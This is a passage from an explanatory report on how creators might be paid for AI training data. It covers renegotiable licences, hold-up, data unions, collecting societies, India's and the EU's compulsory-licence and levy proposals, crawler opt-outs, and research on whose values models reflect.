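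Renewable licences deal with unknown future uses by letting the parties renegotiate the price. *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) describes the terms that data licences often contain, such as an expiry date, a limit on the purposes of use, a ban on passing the data on, and a right to updates. A licence for training data also needs a clause covering models already trained on the data when the licence expires. Otherwise the developer can keep selling the old model, or use its answers to train the next one, without opening the licensed files again.

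Payment per use suits small websites because it avoids negotiation. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) compares it with bulk licences, which give large publishers a predictable income but charge the same rate for valuable technical manuals and routine news. The paper also rejects auctions, because any number of crawlers (programs that collect web pages) can read a page at once, so there is nothing scarce to bid for. Websites can now charge crawlers for each visit through Cloudflare and TollBit. This is not payment for each use in training, because a company can pay once to collect a page and then use it to train every model it ever builds.

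Paying contributors in equity covers every future use of their data and needs no attribution. But it makes their income depend on the developer's managers, competitors and debts, and one dataset has almost no effect on the value of the shares. In the bad case, a developer that had tested the $10 million dataset would refuse to give up $300,000 of shares for it, just as it would refuse to pay cash. Contributors may also have to wait years to sell shares in a private company.

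A revenue pool spreads the risk across many contributors, and a fixed percentage of revenue is easy to audit. But someone still has to set the percentage and choose a rule for dividing the money. A rule based on attribution brings back the incentives to copy and split work.

### Uses nobody has imagined

The uncertainty discussed so far can be given odds. The $10 million dataset works out one time in ten, and even a seller who doesn't know that can understand the gamble. The voice actor who recorded satellite-navigation phrases in 2012 was in a different position if neither side had thought of voice generators. They couldn't have disagreed about the odds of a use that hadn't occurred to either of them. Leppälä argues more generally that people can't assign probabilities to kinds of information they are unaware of.

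Arrow's ideal economy has a similar limit, since its markets can only cover events that someone has named in advance. It has a market for wheat delivered only if it rains and another for wheat delivered only if it doesn't, so farmers can sell their risks. A 2012 contract could hardly have set a price for use in a voice generator if nobody had named that use.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what happens in every situation. All long contracts are incomplete, so it matters who decides what the contract doesn't cover. If the actor signed away all rights in the recordings, the company decides and can train its voice generator on them without paying more, but if the actor licensed them only for navigation, the company needs the actor's permission.

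Keeping that right is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee a share of the profits. Suppose the company asks for permission before it starts building the generator, when it could still hire another actor for $20,000. The first actor can't demand much more than that, even if the generator will earn millions, unless their voice is famous or unusual.

Suppose instead that the company trains the generator first and asks the actor afterwards. Replacing the recordings would then mean hiring another actor and training again, at a cost of perhaps $1 million. The actor can demand up to about $1,020,000, though the recordings are no better than before. Economists call this hold-up. Companies that foresee it ask first, or refuse to sign anything that leaves the right with the actor.

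Hold-up is a much bigger worry for a model trained on a million people's work. If each of them could object to a new use, a single objection might force the developer to retrain the whole model. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to want broad, permanent rights, but that doesn't justify paying the same price for those rights as for a single use.

A contract can avoid both extremes by letting the new use go ahead and settling the payment later. The parties could list easily observed events that reopen the price, such as the launch of a new kind of product, the transfer of the data to another company, or revenue above a set amount. If they can't agree on a new price within, say, three months, an arbitrator sets one. The developer may carry on in the meantime, so the actor can't hold it up, and the actor can renegotiate the payment without having had to predict voice generators.

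Copyright law can let creators reopen old deals even if their contracts don't. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets authors and performers claim more money if their original pay is disproportionately low compared with the later revenue from their work. This rule suits a voice generator well, but a novelist would have to show how much of a chatbot's revenue came from the novel. In the United States, authors can generally end a transfer of their rights after 35 years, so from 2047 the actor could reclaim any copyright signed away in 2012. The American rule doesn't apply to works made for hire, which include the emails employees write at work.

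## Would collective licences, levies or public funding avoid the valuation problem?

A right to reopen a contract helps a voice actor who signed one, but most people whose writing was used to train a language model never signed anything with the developer. Negotiating with each of them would cost more than most of their shares are worth. Collective licences, levies or public funding could replace those negotiations with one payment for a large group, but somebody would still have to decide how large the payment is and how to divide it.

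| Scheme | Who sets the total | Who gets the money | What happens to the valuation problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative or union | Bargaining with developers | Members, by a rule they choose | Only the group's value matters in the bargain |
| Collecting society | Bargaining, sometimes with a court as a fallback | Rights holders, by records of use | Training leaves no useful records |
| Compulsory licence | A law or a public body | Usually rights holders, through a collecting society | Moves to whoever sets the rate |
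| Levy on AI revenue | A law | Whoever the law names | Later success counts automatically, but nobody knows the right rate |
| Equal dividend | A law | Everyone, equally | Nobody has to value individual contributions |
| Public commissioning | A public budget | People who make the chosen data | The fund has to guess which data will be useful |

### Bargaining as a group

Members of a data cooperative pool their data, decide together who may use it and share the proceeds. The data labour unions that Posner and Weyl proposed would work in much the same way, but could also threaten to strike.

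Bargaining together can correct one fault in individual prices. Anna and Ruth sold their shopping records for very little because each expected the other to sell. If they bargained as a pair, they would ask for at least $12.50, which is what their privacy is worth to them. The records are worth only $10 to the company, so it would not buy them.

A group's contribution is also easier to value than each member's. A developer can train a model without any newspapers and see how much worse it gets, so newspapers that bargain together know roughly how much the model would lose without them. They still have to divide the money, but they can vote for a rule, such as equal shares or payment by the word, instead of measuring what each article added.

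A collective's threat to withhold its members' work fails if the developer can get equivalent work elsewhere. A good model needs so little Rust code that a few programmers selling theirs separately could break a strike by the rest. Each member would also be tempted to leave and sell during a strike. Dai and colleagues leave open whether people would join such a collective voluntarily or whether the law would have to make them.

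Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make a broader case for collective bargaining. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero. Copyright and the difficulty of digesting large amounts of text used to protect sellers from this. AI removes much of that protection, because a model can extract the facts from an article without reproducing its wording. Vincent and colleagues expect the gains to go increasingly to those with the capital to exploit public information, while others lose their incentive to produce it.

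At present, they argue, information is either under one owner's private control or public. They want trusted bodies to hold it for large groups and release it on negotiated terms. These would include payment, limits on what developers may do with the data, and duties to report on its use.

Vincent and colleagues don't claim to avoid the valuation problem. They want researchers to improve attribution so that a group's members can tell a good offer from a bad one. The group could probably manage with much cruder estimates, since it needs to value only its collection as a whole.

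#### Competition law

When independent sellers agree on a price, competition law usually treats them as a cartel. American law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but most novelists, photographers and freelance journalists are not employees. Vincent and colleagues think this may be the most basic obstacle to their plan, because people who fear prosecution won't organise. They ask competition authorities for a "safe harbor", a published rule stating which joint ventures are legal. They also suggest that American states may be able to authorise some of these ventures.

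Lawmakers have a reason to be wary of such unions. A union that controlled nearly all journalism would be the only seller of data that many developers can use at once. Like the owner of the customer-service transcripts, it might earn most by charging a price that only the largest developer could pay. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a labour cartel. An exemption from competition law could reduce the danger by requiring the union to offer small developers cheaper terms, though the union would then need to know roughly what its data are worth to each buyer.

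Developers might gain from clearer rules too, according to the Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*. If a lab expected to lose $5 billion in contracts to a competitor that trained a cheap model on the lab's answers, rules that prevented this would leave the lab $2 billion better off, even after $2 billion in back payments and $1 billion in new data fees. This depends on the rules stopping the copying, and the lab would do better still if it could get protection for its own answers without paying for anyone else's work.

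The newsletter post also notes that people who publish their knowledge for anyone to use can weaken the bargaining position of people who want to sell something similar. It suggests keeping open publication easy and telling sellers frankly how much free material they are competing with.

### An intermediary with full information

Dai and colleagues found that a single powerful developer underpays creators and discourages original ones most. They show how a data intermediary could fix this by bargaining for all the creators together. It signs one contract with the developer, promises each creator a payment that depends on their work, and breaks even.

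The doctor's ten hours of case-writing would add $1,000 to the developer's income and cost the doctor $500 in effort and lost time. But with a plain hourly rate, the developer would have to pay the doctor the full $1,000 to get all ten hours done. If the developer also had to pay the $100 cost of running the intermediary, it would lose $100 and refuse to sign.

The intermediary therefore uses a two-part payment. An hourly rate gets the right amount of work done, and a fixed sum shares out the gain. If neither side has a better alternative, it works like this:

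1. The total gain is $1,000 − $500 − $100 = $400.
2. The intermediary and the developer bargain over the $400. If they are equally strong, each side gets $200.
3. The developer pays $100 an hour minus a fixed $200, or $800 for ten hours, and keeps $200.
4. The intermediary covers its $100 of costs and pays the doctor $100 an hour minus a fixed $300. That comes to $700, which is $200 more than the work cost the doctor.

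The tenth hour still earns the doctor $100, so the doctor works all ten. The fixed sums affect only who ends up with the money. Here they are deductions, so a doctor who did nothing would in theory owe $300. The intermediary could take the $300 out of the doctor's pay instead of charging it up front.

With many creators, the intermediary divides their combined gain according to what each adds to the total benefit. The weight for creator *i* is proportional to

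*hᵢ × ∫ (∂S/∂hᵢ) dτ, with everyone's work at τ times its ideal level, from τ = 0 to 1*

Here *hᵢ* is the creator's ideal amount of work and *S* is the total gain after costs. The formula increases everyone's work in step from nothing to the ideal level, and credits each creator with what their own increases add along the way. If the doctor's cases add $500 after costs and two colleagues with overlapping cases add $400 between them, the doctor gets five-ninths of the creators' gain and the colleagues get two-ninths each, so overlapping work earns less but still earns something.

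This scheme counters the developer's market power, but it assumes that the intermediary already knows what the work costs each creator, what each could earn elsewhere, how much their work overlaps, and what a better model is worth to the developer. Dai and colleagues present it as a benchmark and say that a central difficulty is finding out how valuable and original content is. They also leave out the possibility that the intermediary would act in its own interest. The creators' bargaining strength is an input to the model, so the model can't predict how much a real intermediary would win.

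Competition law matters in this example because the intermediary depends on the creators agreeing not to deal with the developer separately. Without that agreement, the developer would bypass the intermediary, since it made $250 without one and makes only $200 here. If both sides could always return to the old arrangement, in which the doctor gained $125, they would have only $25 of extra gain to bargain over. Dai and colleagues think such an intermediary would probably need a legal exemption from competition law.

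### Collecting societies

Musicians already license some of their rights collectively. ASCAP and BMI, two American collecting societies, each let radio stations and bars play any song in its catalogue for one fee. If a society and a customer can't agree on the fee, a federal court can set it.

A blanket licence, which charges a single fee for a whole catalogue, suits nonrival data well. A developer that paid by the book would skip every book it expected to add less than its price, even though using it would cost society nothing. Under a blanket licence, adding a book doesn't raise the fee, so the developer has no reason to leave it out.

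Dividing a collective licence fee is harder for AI training than for music. Music societies can count how often a station plays a song. Training has no comparable count, because the number of times a developer runs a book through the training program doesn't show how much the model learned from it. A society could divide the money between broad categories by retraining the model without each one and comparing the results, then pay within each category by a simple rule such as the number of words.

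Past sales prices could also guide the fee at first since, as Dai and colleagues point out, people bought novels and newspapers long before AI companies wanted them. Such prices will become a worse guide if AI companies become the main customers for new work, because medical cases written only for training, for example, have no other price. They are already a rough guide, since a dictionary of a small language may sell very few copies and still teach a model things it could hardly learn anywhere else.

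### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence takes away the owner's right to refuse. American law already has several. A musician can record a published song without the songwriter's permission by paying a set rate, and cable companies can retransmit broadcast programmes under a similar rule. For AI training, such a licence would prevent one author's objection from forcing a developer to retrain. The valuation problem would remain, because the body setting the rate would have to guess what the data are worth with less information than the developer has. Owners who disliked the rate could not withhold their data, as a cooperative can when it dislikes an offer.

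#### India

An expert committee that India's industry department formed in April 2025 rejected both free use of copyrighted works and ordinary voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee's first working paper, published on 8 December 2025, instead proposes a compulsory blanket licence for all copyrighted works that a developer has accessed lawfully, as Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* explains.

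Under the plan, a single body called CRCAT would collect royalties and pass them to rights holders. The royalties would be linked to revenue and also cover past training, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, as the Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reported.

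Linking royalties to revenue deals with one kind of unknown value, since payments rise if the models prove profitable. Charging them only after launch spares developers from paying for experiments that earn nothing, but rights holders then share the risk of failure. Neither feature helps decide what percentage of revenue is fair, or how to divide the royalties between, say, a poet and a newspaper.

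The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second working paper within two months of the first but hadn't prepared it by October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). India's courts may also limit the reach of such a law. Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI has told the Delhi High Court, in a case brought by the news agency ANI, that Indian copyright law can't cover training on servers abroad.

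If OpenAI is right, a licence for copying works in India would miss most foreign developers. India could instead charge companies that sell AI services there, wherever they trained the models. Such a charge would be hard to tell apart from a tax. The legal scholar Scaria (2026) had already raised this objection in the title of a critique, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*

#### The European Union

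EU law currently lets companies copy works for data mining without paying, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice. Developers need permission to mine a reserved work, so an owner who opts out can try to negotiate payment.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to the Parliament's summary, members consider current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI companies and recommend an additional legal framework. They want developers to list every copyrighted work they have used. If the list is incomplete, courts could presume that a developer used a given work unless the developer proves otherwise. Members also want the same rules to apply to every company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it trained its models,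 which is the opposite of OpenAI's position in India.

The resolution isn't binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it would "explore the need" for measures that make licences easier to agree. It is reviewing the 2019 copyright directive and studying a central register of opt-outs, but it did not commit to a levy or a compulsory licence. When the Commission replied, the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on how the data-mining exception applies to AI.

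Under the Commission's existing rules, developers provide a summary of their training data that names the most heavily scraped tenth of web domains. A full list of works would be much more useful to a collecting society, which can't pay a novelist without knowing that the novel was in the data. Neither the summary nor a full list would show what the novel added to the model.

### What required payment can do to creators' sales

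Governments that require payment may not get the market they expect. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them. The model has two photographers with different styles, one better than the other, and customers whose tastes range between those styles. The AI can match any customer's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for all human pictures and another for AI pictures.

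If the platform pays nothing for training data, each photographer has to cover their costs by selling pictures. If the weaker photographer leaves, the AI loses their training data and gets worse. The platform therefore keeps human pictures cheap enough for the weaker photographer to stay in business.

If the platform has to share its AI income, the weaker photographer can earn enough from that share without selling any pictures. The platform no longer needs to protect those sales, so it raises the price of human pictures and steers customers to the AI. The table applies Luo and colleagues' formulas to the values in their illustration, scaled to 1,000 customers and prices of a few dollars.

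| | No payment for training | Required payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $0 | $712 |
| Better photographer's income after costs | $277 | $814 |
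| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they pay | $621 | $28 |
| Total | $5,187 | $5,443 |

Under required payment, the AI takes more customers only because human pictures cost more. Both photographers earn more, and the total rises because the AI matches many customers' tastes more closely than either photographer does. Customers lose nearly all their gain, since the platform charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to them. The platform would rather not pay in this example, but Luo and colleagues find that it can prefer to pay when photographers have higher costs, because keeping them in business through sales is then expensive.

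The difference grows as the AI improves. Without payment for training, the platform raises only the AI price, and human sales don't change. With payment, it also keeps raising the price of human pictures, until even the better photographer sells nothing and both photographers' only income is from training.

These results depend on several modelling choices, most importantly that photographers take their data with them when they leave. This assumption fits licences that need renewing, or a platform that depends on a steady supply of new pictures. If the platform could keep the old pictures for ever, it would have less reason to protect anyone's sales, even when it paid nothing. The weaker photographer might then lose both customers and income, and required payment would look much better.

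The model has only two photographers, so each departure does serious damage to the AI. On a site with 100,000 photographers, one departure would hardly matter, so the protection in the unpaid case is probably weaker than the model suggests. The model's platform also controls the price of human pictures, as Shutterstock does. A chatbot company doesn't set the price of novels, so this mechanism can't explain what would happen to novelists.

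How the platform divides the money also affects whether photographers stay. In the main model, it splits the photographers' share of AI income equally, and each gets $763 before costs. If it paid them by their contribution to the AI's quality, the weaker one would get about $555, still more than enough to stay. But if the weaker photographer's pictures did much less for quality, payment by contribution might not cover the photographer's costs, whereas an equal split still would in the cases Luo and colleagues examine. Paying for measured quality can therefore drive away a photographer the platform would want to keep, because customers find the AI much easier to steer when it has learned both styles.

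Luo and colleagues also assume that getting the right picture out of the AI takes no effort. Their result still holds if prompting takes some effort, but if it takes enough, the weaker photographer regains some customers. They leave open whether photographers would keep making new pictures for training income alone.

### Levies and dividends

A levy is a charge set by law, and it needn't depend on copyright. Several European countries add one to the price of recording devices or blank discs to compensate artists for private copying. A levy on AI revenue could fund payments for forum posts and other traces as well as for books, and it would apply wherever the company had trained the model. Like a blanket licence, it wouldn't discourage a developer from training on one more book.

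A levy on revenue would discourage businesses with thin profit margins. Suppose a developer has $1 billion in revenue and $950 million in costs. A 10% levy takes $100 million, which turns a $50 million profit into a $50 million loss, so the developer has to raise prices, cut costs or close. A levy on profit would avoid this, but companies have more ways to hide profit than revenue. Deciding what counts as AI revenue is also difficult when a search engine puts an AI summary above its advertisements.

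Lawmakers have to set a levy's rate without knowing how much of AI companies' revenue is due to data rather than to engineers and computers. A levy replaces millions of unanswerable questions about the value of individual contributions with one about the value of data as a whole. That question is also unanswerable, but a legislature can at least settle on a rate by vote. It then has to decide who gets the money.

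An equal dividend is the simplest answer. Nobody has to show that their writing was in the data, and nobody earns more by copying work. But the payments are small. Ten per cent of $100 billion in annual AI revenue, divided among 5 billion people, is $2 each, and sending the money might cost a good part of that.

A dividend for one country looks better, since the same $10 billion would give each of about 340 million US residents $29, but contributors elsewhere would get nothing. A 10% levy could pay 5 billion people $1,000 a year only if AI companies had $50 trillion in annual revenue, more than two-fifths of current world output. A dividend like this could matter a great deal if AI took over much of the economy, but the reason for paying it would then be that people had lost their income, and the quality of the data they had contributed would hardly matter.

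### Paying for new work

The same $10 billion goes much further when fewer people share it.

| Use of $10 billion a year | People paid | Each receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend | 5 billion | $2 |
| Equal payment to professional creators | 10 million | $1,000 |
| Commissions at $100 an hour, full time | 50,000 | $200,000 |

The first two rows show payments for work that people have mostly done already. In the third, the money buys 100 million hours of new work, not counting the cost of choosing projects and checking results. A fund that commissions data doesn't need to know what any contributor added to a finished model. It can pay people for their time, as Mercor does, and let them keep the money even if the data prove useless.

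A public fund can also pay for data that the market would not produce, such as the customer-service transcripts, which cost $100,000 to make, more than sales at any single price would bring in. The fund could then give the transcripts to all three developers and to the student who has $50.

The fund would still have to guess, before anyone writes the transcripts, whether they will be worth more than the $100,000 they cost. If they turn out to be worth $60,000, it will have wasted $40,000 of public money. Developers know more about what their models lack, but they would have reason to exaggerate their needs if somebody else were paying. Asking them to cover part of the cost would reduce that incentive, although each might then wait for the others to pay. The fund would also have to avoid buying data that developers would have commissioned anyway.

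Free public data would also lower the price of similar private data, which would benefit developers and their customers but hurt people selling existing archives. Commissioning new data can't compensate people for past use of their work, so the author of a 1998 novel would get nothing from the fund for that book.

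## Whose knowledge and values would a data market put into models?

A public fund that commissions data in effect chooses what models will know. In a market, no one makes that choice as a whole. Some owners refuse to sell, developers buy the data that improves the products they charge for, and models learn from the data that gets sold. Free scraping also leaves people out, so a market would replace one lopsided collection with another.

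### Who withdraws

The best evidence about refusal comes from the web. A site's owner can post a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers to stay away, and since August 2023 OpenAI has said that its training crawler, GPTBot, will obey. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected these files from the million most visited sites in September 2025. About a tenth of the sites, and a quarter of the top thousand, blocked GPTBot completely. The table covers 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, had scored for accuracy and political leaning.

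| News outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Both studies used the same ratings, so they don't independently confirm that accurate outlets block crawlers more often, but the ratings would have to be very wrong to produce a gap this large.

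Some of these outlets are bargaining for payment. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti noticed that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block its rivals', because they have licensing agreements with OpenAI. If every such outlet sold licenses, accurate news would return to training data, but only for developers that could afford it. Outlets that publish false stories presumably charge nothing because they want the reach.

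Many site owners have made no decision about opting out. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and worked out who had written each opt-out. Only 0.7% of German sites and 3.8% of Czech ones had opted out. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs were defaults set by a platform or hosting company, such as Shoptet, which runs online shops. Opt-outs that were on by default covered 60–95% of a company's customer sites, while those that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. A platform's default can therefore withdraw thousands of people's text, much as Reddit's contract with Google sold its users' text, and few of those people will change the setting either way.

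### What a model loses when sites opt out

FineWeb is a cleaned collection of English web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb from accurate news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They don't claim that sites blocking crawlers caused these changes, but the timing is consistent with it. In September 2022, balanced and partisan sites blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, the free archive behind FineWeb, at about the same low rate. Three years later, 18.5% of balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of partisan sites on either side.

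Leaving out sites that opt out of AI training seems to have had little effect so far on what models know. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, and another on the same pages minus every site that had opted out by January 2025, which removed 8% of the text. The first model averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge, and the second averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained without those sites or 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6%. Other sites republish a lot of news, and the researchers think this replaces most of what was removed.

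They did find losses in narrower areas. The model without the opted-out sites was worse at handling facts from tables and at spotting false statements written to mislead it. They also found a loss in medicine. When they took a model trained on 1.6 trillion words and word-pieces and restored the missing medical pages for the last stretch of training, its score on biomedical research questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%.

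These experiments used small models and tested knowledge, so they can't show whether a model with a smaller share of careful journalism in its training data would respond more favorably to conspiracy theories. They were also in English. In the Norwegian experiments, newspapers did raise the average score, probably because fewer other sites carry the same facts in Norwegian. A publisher's refusal therefore reduces a model's knowledge most in a language where no other source repeats what it prints.

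### What developers look for

Buyers also do some of the selecting. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label whether each of 5.6 million items from widely used public datasets involved anything specific to a culture, such as a festival, a local custom or a political dispute. The table gives the share that did, next to the share of mathematics.

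| Stage of training | Dataset | Cultural content | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% | 0.1% |
| Examples of following instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 42% |
| Comparisons of answers | UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 89% |

The drop in cultural content after pretraining is partly an artefact of the labelling. The labeller was given whole documents for pretraining but only the prompts for later stages, and prompts are shorter, with less room for cultural content. The labeller's agreement with human judges was also modest. But 23.9% of the items in a collection of real conversations donated by users had cultural content, so people seem to ask about cultural topics far more often than reasoning data cover them.

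Nobody sold these datasets to a developer, so they are only indirect evidence about purchases. They show what the people who assemble post-training data think is worth including. A company that pays for data has even more reason to favour coding and mathematics, where customers pay for better performance and a program can check the answers. A powerful buyer also underpays original work the most, which further tilts the data toward coding and mathematics.

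Dealing with a seller has a fixed cost, however much data the seller owns. Suppose licensing and cleaning any archive takes $50,000 worth of lawyers' and engineers' time. That adds a twentieth of a cent per word for 100 million words of English journalism, but ten cents per word for 500,000 words of Welsh letters, before the owner gets anything. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe individual creators as too small for AI labs to deal with. The largest disclosed licences are mostly with English-language companies such as News Corp and Reddit. Jia and colleagues warn that if creators get no share, future datasets will be smaller and less representative.

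Scraping also favors English. English was the main language of about half of the million most visited sites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, followed by Japanese at 6.2%. But a crawler can collect a small Welsh site for almost nothing, while a licensing department would probably never contact its owner.

### Paying for smaller languages

If the market won't buy enough text in a language, somebody can pay people to produce it. Karya, a non-profit organisation in India, pays people about $5 an hour, far above the local minimum wage, to record and transcribe Indian languages, and passes money on to them when it resells the data, according to *Time*'s *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Rewards* (2023). Paying adds voices that a purely free collection would lack, because these speakers had no useful recordings to scrape.

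Some communities don't want to sell their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018 through a community competition, then refused to give the recordings to outside technology companies, as *Wired* reported in *Māori are trying to save their language from Big Tech* (2021). It used them to build its own speech-recognition tools. A developer who relied on buying data would conclude that Māori data were unavailable at any reasonable price, and its model would be worse at Māori, which some people would consider a loss and others would not.

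Training a model on more text in a language doesn't guarantee that it will reflect the views of that language's speakers. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with general models, using national surveys and questions about local practices. The Indian-language models matched Indian values no better than the general models, and sometimes worse. The researchers blame the Western slant of web pretraining, which they say translated or small-scale local data can't undo, and call for text written in the region. In a compatible result, Sahu and colleagues found that as they added languages to a dataset, it covered more places, but the share of cultural content stopped rising. The Aya dataset, which volunteers wrote in dozens of languages, had cultural content in 68% of its items, so who writes the data seems to matter more than the number of languages.

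### The people who rate answers

Companies hire raters to shape a model's judgement directly, but these raters are a narrow group. Many data labellers earn about $2 an hour and live in low-income countries, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *AI Horizons*, and that pay drives skilled workers away, leaving those for whom it is worth taking. Raters also usually follow a guideline the developer has written, so hiring them in Nairobi doesn't necessarily put Kenyan opinions into the model.

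Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people for their own opinions instead. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and score the replies, without telling them what counted as a good reply. The task took 70 minutes on average, so the total pay was roughly £16,000, less than Mercor's average contractor would earn in 250 hours.

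Model rankings depended on who did the rating. One small model from Mistral rose seven places among African participants, and a Llama model fell seven among Asian participants. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone in the United States. When 100 men chose, the typical result was worse for the population than when a representative group of 100 did. When 100 white people chose, the average American was slightly better off than under the representative group, but non-white Americans were worse off. Whichever model a group picked, people ranked its reply first among the four they saw no more than 45% of the time.

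Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on ratings from different social groups. Their 1,095 American and German raters judged answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Models trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative, white rather than Black, or female rather than male participants scored 3.4 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness.

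The researchers' own choices had larger effects. Training on every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on only the majority rating. A developer could therefore buy ratings from a balanced panel and lose most of that balance by keeping only the majority view.

#### Raters can only choose from the menu

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a further obstacle, which is that models' replies reflect a narrower range of values than people's preferences do. With the polling company YouGov, they recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw everyday prompts with several replies, some written to express opposing values. One reply to a grieving person might offer religious comfort and another practical advice.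 People's preferences varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preferences.

Preference data usually come from showing raters up to four replies from such models. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four expressed a traditional outlook, or one that put security first. A religious rater in Brazil can then pick only the least secular of four secular replies, and the developer records this as her preference. Hiring more Brazilian raters wouldn't fix this, but asking a single model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons in the five countries, released as the Community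 Alignment dataset.

### Whose opinions models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. It found that models further trained on human feedback had moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This was a useful early result, but the models are long out of date and the study covered only the United States.

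Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did something similar for Europe with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They put the European Social Survey's questions on values and opinions to each model 20 times and compared its most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question the score is

*1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of points on the scale)*

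so a person who always agrees with the model scores 1. The average score was between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on the model.

Richer and better-educated people were closer to the models, as were people in Scandinavia and central Europe. Swedes were 0.09 closer than Bulgarians, which is about nine-tenths of a point on a ten-point question. People living comfortably on their income were 0.04 closer than those finding it hardest to manage, and Protestants were 0.05 closer than Muslims. Differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for education, income and similar factors.

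These gaps are consistent but small, and some may be deliberate. Several questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples, topics on which most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. A model that matched the average respondent on every question would also reproduce that respondent's prejudices. Models from American, French and Chinese companies showed broadly the same pattern, so the gaps are hard to attribute to any one company's raters.

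Outside Europe the mismatch can be larger. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on ten personal dilemmas, set in ten countries, with the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was more individualistic than local opinion. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at more than twice the average. For Japan, the advice was less individualistic than local opinion, because it fit an old stereotype of the country better than its current views.

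### How far bought data decide a model's values

Purchased ratings are only one influence on these answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which developers train to predict raters' judgements. Several were trained on identical ratings, but some started from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They still differed systematically in the values they favoured, and the paper traced the differences to the original models. Two developers could therefore buy the same ratings and end up with models that favour different values, because of pretraining that drew mostly on text obtained for free.

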